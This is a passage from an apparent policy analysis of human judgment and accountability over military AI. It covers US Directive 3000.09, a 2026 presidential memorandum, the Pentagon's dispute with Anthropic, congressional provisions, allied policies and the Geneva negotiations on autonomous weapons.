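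Others would extend responsibility to the people who design and approve the system. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that approval of the final strike comes too late, since software has already positioned forces and ranked targets by then. They want engineers to build the commander's intent into the system as constraints and weightings, and they want responsibility to cover both decisions and the architecture that produces them. Their formal version applies a weighting function to an agent's behaviour. The function preserves slow-changing (low-frequency) elements such as policy, and damps or amplifies quick reactions. They do not explain how to measure the "frequency" of a decision, so for now the mathematics is closer to a metaphor than a design.

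Their point about timing is sound, but spreading responsibility across more people can also leave each with little of it. For the lorry, investigators might find that an engineer left timber lorries out of the test images, an official certified the agent for a different forest, and a commander extended its use by a week. Each contribution looks minor. Richard and colleagues propose stating the conditions under which test evidence expires and making a named person responsible for each remaining uncertainty. Nichols would have units preserve the model versions, orders, agents' tasks and human interventions. Together, these measures would let investigators at least establish who had accepted the risk that lorries would confuse the agent.

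### Officers who would command agents

Nichols wants the armed forces to stop "using" agents and start commanding them. He draws partly on his own experience running dozens of agents in his basement, where they look for underpriced computer hardware. He reports that they can work to an intent when he is out of reach, but concedes that a hobby whose failures cost him only money does not translate to combat. His proposal is therefore cautious. About half a dozen officers would each lead a unit of agents for a year, with ten people including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. They would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force. Starting with intelligence makes sense because many of its mistakes are reversible, though labelling launchers for a waiting aircraft would come close to his limit on physical force.

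Such officers would need a different education. American University's article on agents and command structures argues that they must learn how agents work and how to build them, using the classroom as a laboratory. Shared training shapes both commanders and subordinates when both are human, but a commander working with agents would have to do much of the adjusting.

Commanders who use AI agents could also delegate less to people. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that networks which show senior leaders the whole battlefield may lead them to direct every move like a chess player instead of coaching subordinates, and may end mission command altogether. Matei and Reed also see a temptation to micromanage, but think AI can counter it by sending detailed data up and only short, relevant guidance down. They also cite a warning that people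 who trust a reliable system too much may let it command them in practice. At the port, a general with a dozen obedient collection agents has little reason to leave the drone to a major. Without that job, the major would no longer be there to catch bad orders on the way down.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects all these arrangements to become obsolete. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he predicts that AI able to match people at every cognitive task will control at least the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. People would still decide whether to start a war. After that, the commander's intent would be the only order they gave, and Lacey expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages.

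The U.S. Army, by contrast, thinks a brief paragraph is enough. Lacey attributes the difference to software's need for written moral limits, which older plans could leave unstated because commanders trusted people to supply them. A document of that size would be closer to a legal code than to Grant's letter. No commander could hold it all in mind, and staff would draft much of it with AI.

His argument from speed is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. An incoming missile or an attack on a computer network may leave no time for a person to act. In the launcher search, the drone needs several minutes to reach the road and the landing is still hours away, so the commander loses very little if an analyst takes two minutes to look at the picture.

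## United States policy on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on how far machines may act for people in combat. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons, so most of an autonomous intelligence network falls outside it, even when the network finds the target that a weapon then destroys. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and revoked the previous administration's limits on AI in intelligence.

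### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how advanced the technology is. Suppose the commander at the port has decided to attack missile launchers in the forest:

- **Semi-autonomous.** An officer picks out one launcher and a missile steers itself there. Software may find, track and prioritise targets and time the shot, provided the operator keeps the decision about which ones to attack.
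- **Autonomous.** An officer sends an armed drone to destroy any launcher it finds. Once active, the drone selects and attacks targets without further intervention.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous.** The same drone hunts for launchers, but an officer can stop an attack. This is a type of autonomous weapon, because the drone fires if the officer does nothing.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the officer chose the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. An officer who selects a convoy of three launchers on the forest road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who selects launchers as a type is using an autonomous one.

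The directive defines an operator as a person, so one AI agent's approval of another agent's target cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous. Feng and colleagues do not rule out this kind of approval, because they allow an agent's "user" to be another AI. But the directive's definitions do not measure how much thought went into a selection, so an officer who clicks on the first entry in a machine's list has selected a target just as much as one who spent an hour on the evidence.

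### What "appropriate" requires

Weapons in all three categories must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. According to the Research Service, human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sets the drone's area, hours and type of target may therefore have exercised enough judgment before take-off, much as Schraagen and Wood argue.

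US policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off. Relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and it also holds for the 2023 text. Yet in 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their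 own targets, which would be unnecessary if it required a human in the loop.

### Senior review

That procedure requires two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must agree. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must agree. They check, among other things, whether the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed realistic tests and a legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

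Semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal weapons used against equipment are exempt from the review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy when the Pentagon reissued it, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Paul Scharre, who wrote the three conditions for meaningful human control with Horowitz, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to start one, and that the new version set out the process. The Arms Control Association also found the two texts "remarkably similar".

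CSIS calls the review "incredibly rigorous", which fairly describes the written criteria, but it is harder to establish how strictly officials apply them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to disclose more, mostly to Congress itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers.

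### A network that feeds a strike

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Applied to the port, these exclusions remove most of the network:

| Part of the operation | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone photographs the forest road | No | It is an unarmed platform |
| Separate software labels a vehicle "launcher" | No | It is not a weapon system |
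| The same software runs inside an armed drone | Yes | It is part of a weapon |
| An agent compiles a list of proposed targets | No | It is not a weapon system |
| An agent breaks into the missile unit's computers | No | It is a cyberspace capability |
| A missile flies to a launcher that an officer picked from the agent's list | Yes, without senior review | The weapon is semi-autonomous |
| The network picks a launcher and fires the missile by itself | Yes, with senior review unless an exemption applies | Network and missile together select and attack the target |

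The directive is meant to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, but it pursues this through the design of the weapon's own controls. This leaves a gap in the case of the missile aimed from the agent's list. The controls must show clearly what the missile will do, but not why the network classified the vehicle as a launcher or which other vehicles it rejected.

An error in targeting data can kill many people even when the weapon works perfectly. NOTUS cites the American strike on a girls' school in Iran in 2026, which reportedly happened because outdated data listed the school as a military facility. If that account is right, better controls on the weapon would not have prevented the strike.

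A wider reading of "weapon system" would include almost any source of information for a weapon, and the exclusion for other systems would then mean very little. A lawyer could still argue for it, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment and services they need to be self-sufficient, and a missile needs a target. The review does extend slightly beyond the weapon, since officials must confirm before fielding that someone is monitoring changes in the weapon's data inputs. The missile in the table does not get that check because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

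CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that fuses intelligence feeds and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of drones as "the piece most often missed". It expects this software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detection to the use of weapons, at which point the directive would apply in full. Until then, software can search, rank and recommend, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an officer makes the final selection. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which is meant to offer commanders options within seconds, fits this description. The directive does not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned cyberattack software, however little supervision it receives, because cyberspace systems are excluded.

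The law of war and the rules of engagement still govern strikes that rely on intelligence software, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But no group of senior officials has to approve a target-listing agent before a headquarters starts using it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised this problem in June 2026, when he asked how the new directive would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems (Vincent, 2026). In his letter, he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026).

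### The order to update the directive

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The defense secretary had 90 days to issue the updated directive and must review it every year. The memorandum gives little guidance on the directive's content. The directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy of faster adoption.

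The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only when accusing competitors of neglecting it. It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This requirement covers intelligence agencies as well as weapons, so it applies more widely than Directive 3000.09. But correcting a system after it has acted would meet the requirement, and that is too late if an aircraft has already attacked a timber lorry.

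The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for upholding its bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties and privacy. Commanders' responsibility for a mistaken strike still comes from military law and the ordinary duties of command.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had not published an updated directive, leaving the 2023 version as the only one the public could examine. The Pentagon may have completed an update without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should have received notice.

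The law firm Crowell warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Gallego worried that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried. He said the existing directive could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said any policy might be out of date within six months.

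Horowitz's trust seems more justified for weapons than for intelligence software. Troops have good reason to reject a missile that might turn back on them, and its failures are hard to miss. When a classifier mistakes a launcher for a lorry, the staff may never find out, so they have less evidence for rejecting the software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again. Updating them would be enough for the weapons themselves, but no change to the three categories would cover the target-listing agent unless the Pentagon also narrowed the exclusions.

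### Limits on AI in intelligence

The June memorandum also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework with a list of prohibited uses, two of which bear directly on military intelligence:

- Agencies could not circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers.
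- They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

The framework also barred agencies from tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights, and from removing human control over presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The White House said it made the change because the Biden memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption" (quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the new memorandum a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

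Trump's memorandum keeps some prohibitions but states them more generally. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and must respect constitutional rights. The civil-liberties group EPIC dismisses these assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a judgment about motives that can't be verified from the text. A simpler objection is that most of the prohibited conduct was already illegal. The older ban on unlabelled AI reports, by contrast, restricted otherwise lawful conduct, and an analyst could easily tell whether a report complied.

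Specific limits may return, because the memorandum ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. The policy must be as consistent as practicable with the rules for civilian agencies, which require human oversight of high-impact uses. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules. In the meantime, the NGA can keep labelling its "machine-generated" products, but the presidential instruction behind such warnings is no longer in force.

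Intelligence agencies also have standards that predate both memorandums. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The analyst who signs the agent's draft at the port would have trouble meeting the requirement on sources, because he or she cannot inspect them.

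These standards concern the quality of the analysis, not how much of it a person did. This makes them useful for agents, whose drafts must meet the same standards as human ones, however fluent they are. The standards are much less useful for the earlier steps of the intelligence cycle, because a machine's "possible launcher" warning sent straight to a ship, or an agent's decision to move a drone, is not a finished assessment. Principles that the director of national intelligence published in 2020 call for human judgment in the use of AI, but mainly where an action could affect people's constitutional rights or civil liberties.

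### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI models can also set limits, through their contracts or in the models themselves. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

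The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February, which Grantham-Philips (2026) covered in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. It then labelled the company a security risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, a federal judge called the government's treatment of Anthropic retaliation, and the ruling protects technology companies' right to challenge national security policy. That right does not extend to deciding how the Pentagon uses their products.

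The Pentagon has a serious argument that command should not rest with AI vendors. Voters can remove a president and courts can try an officer, but neither can do much about a company's terms of use. A force that depends on a model also needs to know that the vendor will not withdraw it during an operation. Trump's memorandum makes this policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system American forces depend on.

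An "any lawful use" term is only as restrictive as the law. American policy permits autonomous weapons under rules that include a review process and a waiver, whereas Anthropic's terms prohibited this use outright. The case for company prohibitions like this is strongest where legislation does not yet cover what the software can do. But these restrictions depend on the company, which could drop them under commercial pressure or for a better contract.

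The memorandum requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House. Some contractual limits might still be allowed, because a written list of forbidden uses does not by itself let a vendor block anything. A model trained to refuse certain requests is harder to reconcile with the policy, because a refusal can stop an operation.

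Of Anthropic's limits, the ban on domestic surveillance would have affected intelligence work most. The restriction on autonomous weapons still allowed a model to sort intelligence and suggest targets to a person, which is much the same gap as in Directive 3000.09. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate the opening strikes of the war with Iran.

### The Senate's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the human-judgment standard into law through its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The text largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim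 of that proposal as keeping human authority over lethal force.

Liang describes a framework that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would write the senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

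Records of target selection would have helped at the port by showing investigators why the network selected a vehicle. The committee's text also covered planning as well as weapons. NOTUS reports that the text would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the planning incorporated appropriate human judgment. Such a rule would probably cover an agent that ranks launchers for a strike, but it might not cover one that only reports them, even though its report could determine what the planners attack.

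NOTUS objects that the text does not specify what human judgment would involve. Liang's list partly answers this, but it describes a system's features and not how people use them. An officer could have a working stop button and a full log but no time to use either. Enforcement was also a weak point, because the bill gave important duties to the Pentagon's testing office when the department's own budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

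Horowitz favoured a law on the central role of people in decisions to use force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill. Rounds's worry about pace applies more strongly to legislation, because Congress usually takes longer than a department to revise a rule. But a department can also weaken its rules more quickly, and without a public vote.

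The House version gave the Pentagon more discretion. It required the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate bill was still the committee's version, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December, according to Smith (2026) in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The bill's titles on procurement and research have no section on human judgment over force. The Senate's framework could still appear in a later title, so this absence does not show that negotiators dropped it. The text was still a bill when it was released, so none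 of these provisions was yet binding.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services would set up a component of it.

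Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that, according to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command, which would prepare autonomous forces for other commands to use.

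The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army, Navy and Air Force use to train and equip their forces. Directive 3000.09 largely separates developing weapons from using them. The services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design and test weapons and certify operators' training, while combatant commanders must use the weapons within their approved limits.

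Special Operations Command already combines the two roles, and the directive names it among the bodies responsible for design and testing. The command in charge of expanding drone warfare did not exist when the 2023 text was written, so the overdue update would have to assign it those duties. Without that change, the new command would have a clear duty to use autonomous weapons as approved, but a less certain duty to design and test them to allow for human judgment. Its unarmed reconnaissance drones would remain outside the directive.

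## Other militaries and the international negotiations

Governments that have stated a position on military AI usually make their firmest promises about weapons that select and attack targets. Some also have rules for all military AI, including software that searches intelligence and proposes targets, but those rules are looser and mostly limited to "appropriate" human oversight. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed a common text on autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years but did not decide whether the result will be a treaty.

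### Britain and Australia

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, which can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. An officer at the port could therefore comply by setting an armed drone's area, hours and type of target, without watching it fly. According to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the ministry describes this as "meaningful human control", though Article 36 had meant that phrase to require more.

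The ministry's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), dated November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI throughout defence. It therefore covers systems that are not weapons, such as a launcher classifier or an agent that drafts assessments. It is an internal directive that binds the ministry's staff, but it is not a law. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects must assess their ethical risks. If the classifier mistook a timber lorry for a launcher, investigators would know which officer to ask. The directive does not settle whether an analyst must look at each label before a warning goes out.

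On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks. The proposal concerns AI in general and does not change the ministry's rules.

Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. The policy covers intelligence software but doesn't specify what a commander must do when that software recommends something. The essay on The Cove illustrates the problem with an invented case in which an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has never met the people who built the intelligence picture and has 90 seconds to decide, including 30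 for the legal officer. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and no published Australian doctrine specifies which applies.

The essay proposes a grid of procedures for each phase of targeting, speed of operation and role the AI plays. It also suggests drills that units could try immediately. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. In another, the legal officer asks whether the evidence would show a lawful target without the AI. At the port, someone would then have to find support for the label "launcher" beyond the classifier's score.

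### NATO and France

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in October 2021 and updated in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover the alliance's Maven Smart System. Their wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. They are political commitments, which each ally carries out in its own way.

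The phrase about judgment and care describes an attitude, which would be hard to test. Under NATO's more specific principle of governability, people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. Engineers can build these capabilities into a network of agents, and inspectors can check whether they work.

Since 2019, France has refused to give life-and-death decisions to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but said it would accept lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Under the committee's definition, a fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people have set. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the refusal rules out little that an army would otherwise buy.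 The refusal also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the French army's Arcadia system as long as people choose the targets.

### China and Russia

China's position looks strict until one reads its definition. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
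- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and an army has little use for a weapon it can't stop. China would accept other autonomous weapons if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. An armed drone hunting launchers near the port would be acceptable if it had a reliable off switch.

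China's military doctrine holds that AI will reshape the entire process of war. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers use the term for conflict in which AI helps forces to sense, decide and act faster than the enemy. Most of that work is intelligence and decision support, which the five features do not cover, so China could adopt the proposed ban without giving up any of the systems its doctrine calls for.

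Russia accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to decide what it involves. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, records the Russian delegate calling human control "an important element" in complying with the law. The delegate also said states should choose its "specific forms and methods", and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under this approach, a state could call almost any arrangement human control. At the same meeting, China said it supported the continuous development of rules but did not say what they should require.

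### Israel and India

Israel has not published a general standard comparable to the American or British ones. Its clearest statement about weapons came in Geneva in September 2026, when its delegate said people could exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Israel's armed forces were unusually direct about intelligence software in 2024, when they responded to reports about targeting in Gaza by saying their systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". That statement describes the systems' purpose but does not specify how long an analyst should spend on a recommendation or which evidence to examine.

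India has argued that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature, and in 2023 it voted against a UN resolution on the subject. In 2024 it introduced a framework for judging whether its own forces' AI is trustworthy. The framework covers intelligence systems as well as weapons and has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human control is not among them, although a tester could hardly establish that a system was safe without asking who could stop it.

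### The Geneva draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. They disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said some states saw gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules.

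From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduced, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could discuss rules without first agreeing to a treaty. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asked states to put this into effect through measures including these:

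- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Users can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting its types of target, area, duration and number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including through learning in the field.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.
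- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Several of these measures resemble what a careful commander would write into an order for an intelligence agent. The draft also asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. But it applied only to autonomous weapons, and it said states "should" take the measures, which is weaker than an obligation.

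The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a stronger text. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for the rest to be limited to objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. This would exclude a timber lorry, which is a military target only while troops use it and may be civilian again by the time a weapon arrives. The ICRC nevertheless considered the experts' draft report of July 2026 good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the report in its current form or a stronger one.

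### "Control and human judgment"

In the experts' final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the arguments. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read to mean that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Britain argued that armed forces use many kinds of control and that humans carry out only some of them, but that legal judgment must remain human. Earlier that day, Portugal had said that control itself must be human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one if the text made the human role explicit.

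Changing the word order would make little difference by itself, because the December draft already allowed people to exercise control through limits they set beforehand. Another proposal would have affected operations far more by requiring people to keep the ability to act on their judgment for as long as the system was operating. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. That is a good reason to exempt air defence, but not a drone that searches a forest for six hours. For such a drone, a duty to keep a working link and an officer on watch would be practical, and it would address the case in which a crew surrenders after launch.

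The ICRC did not ask for continuous control either. Its delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since Britain and Israel also accept that people must judge the likely effects.

The more important dispute was whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC said states needed all of them, though the details could vary. Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. If a state may choose from the list, it can set a wide area, skip the limit on the number of attacks and still say it exercises control.

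### Whether the definition reaches an intelligence network

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated".

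EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording may cover much more than the older drafts did. The older drafts would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new text, a network's sensors and analysis software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they can contribute to an attack. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

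At the port, this definition could cover software that the American directive leaves out. If a drone's camera detected a vehicle, an agent labeled it a launcher and a missile battery fired without anyone intervening, the drone, the agent and the battery would all be parts of the weapon. The agent might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare and gave the campaign group its name. If an officer chose the vehicle from the agent's list, the definition would normally not cover the combination.

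A network that needs an officer's approval for each strike might still be covered if the staff could switch that requirement off. Before the report was adopted, the chair recorded an understanding, which the United Nations transcribed, that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its purpose. Read literally, this would include a network that can attack by itself, even while its users still approve every strike. Governments that have bought such networks are likely to contest that reading.

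Like the Pentagon, the chair counted a particular formation as a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, but not a category such as "missile launchers". On this point, the American rule and the Geneva text would classify most weapons the same way.

### The changes of the last day

The *Washington Post* reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of safeguards from the experts' text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says these included a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two governments removed wording on predictable and reliable operation and on ethical considerations. Each government reportedly brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up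 with the edits.

The *Post* based its account on documents and on three people with knowledge of the talks. Austria's delegate partly supported the account publicly at the September preparatory meeting, saying that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The delegate did not name those delegations.

Losing the requirement for predictability and reliability is serious because preset limits give people control over a weapon only if it stays within them. The effect of losing the human review is harder to judge. An autonomous weapon by definition selects its target without human intervention, so requiring a person to check each target would have made it a different kind of weapon. The deleted passage may instead have called for a more general legal assessment, as the December draft did.

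### The November review conference

The experts' report went to a review conference of the convention's members in Geneva in the third week of November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the conference and openly criticizes both governments. Most states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the operative words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on.

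The majority then made concessions through Friday night. In the text, a "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and then, at about two in the morning, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the phrase was gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The final decision gives the experts until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland's description is reasonable, because the experts now have a deadline and an instruction to produce an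 instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the final text, because it must be adopted by consensus.

Support for a treaty is wide, but sources differ on what the count of supporters includes. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents all 98 as supporters, while JURIST describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Even a smaller majority could write a treaty outside the convention, but the states that build the most advanced systems would probably not join it.

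### Rules for military AI beyond weapons

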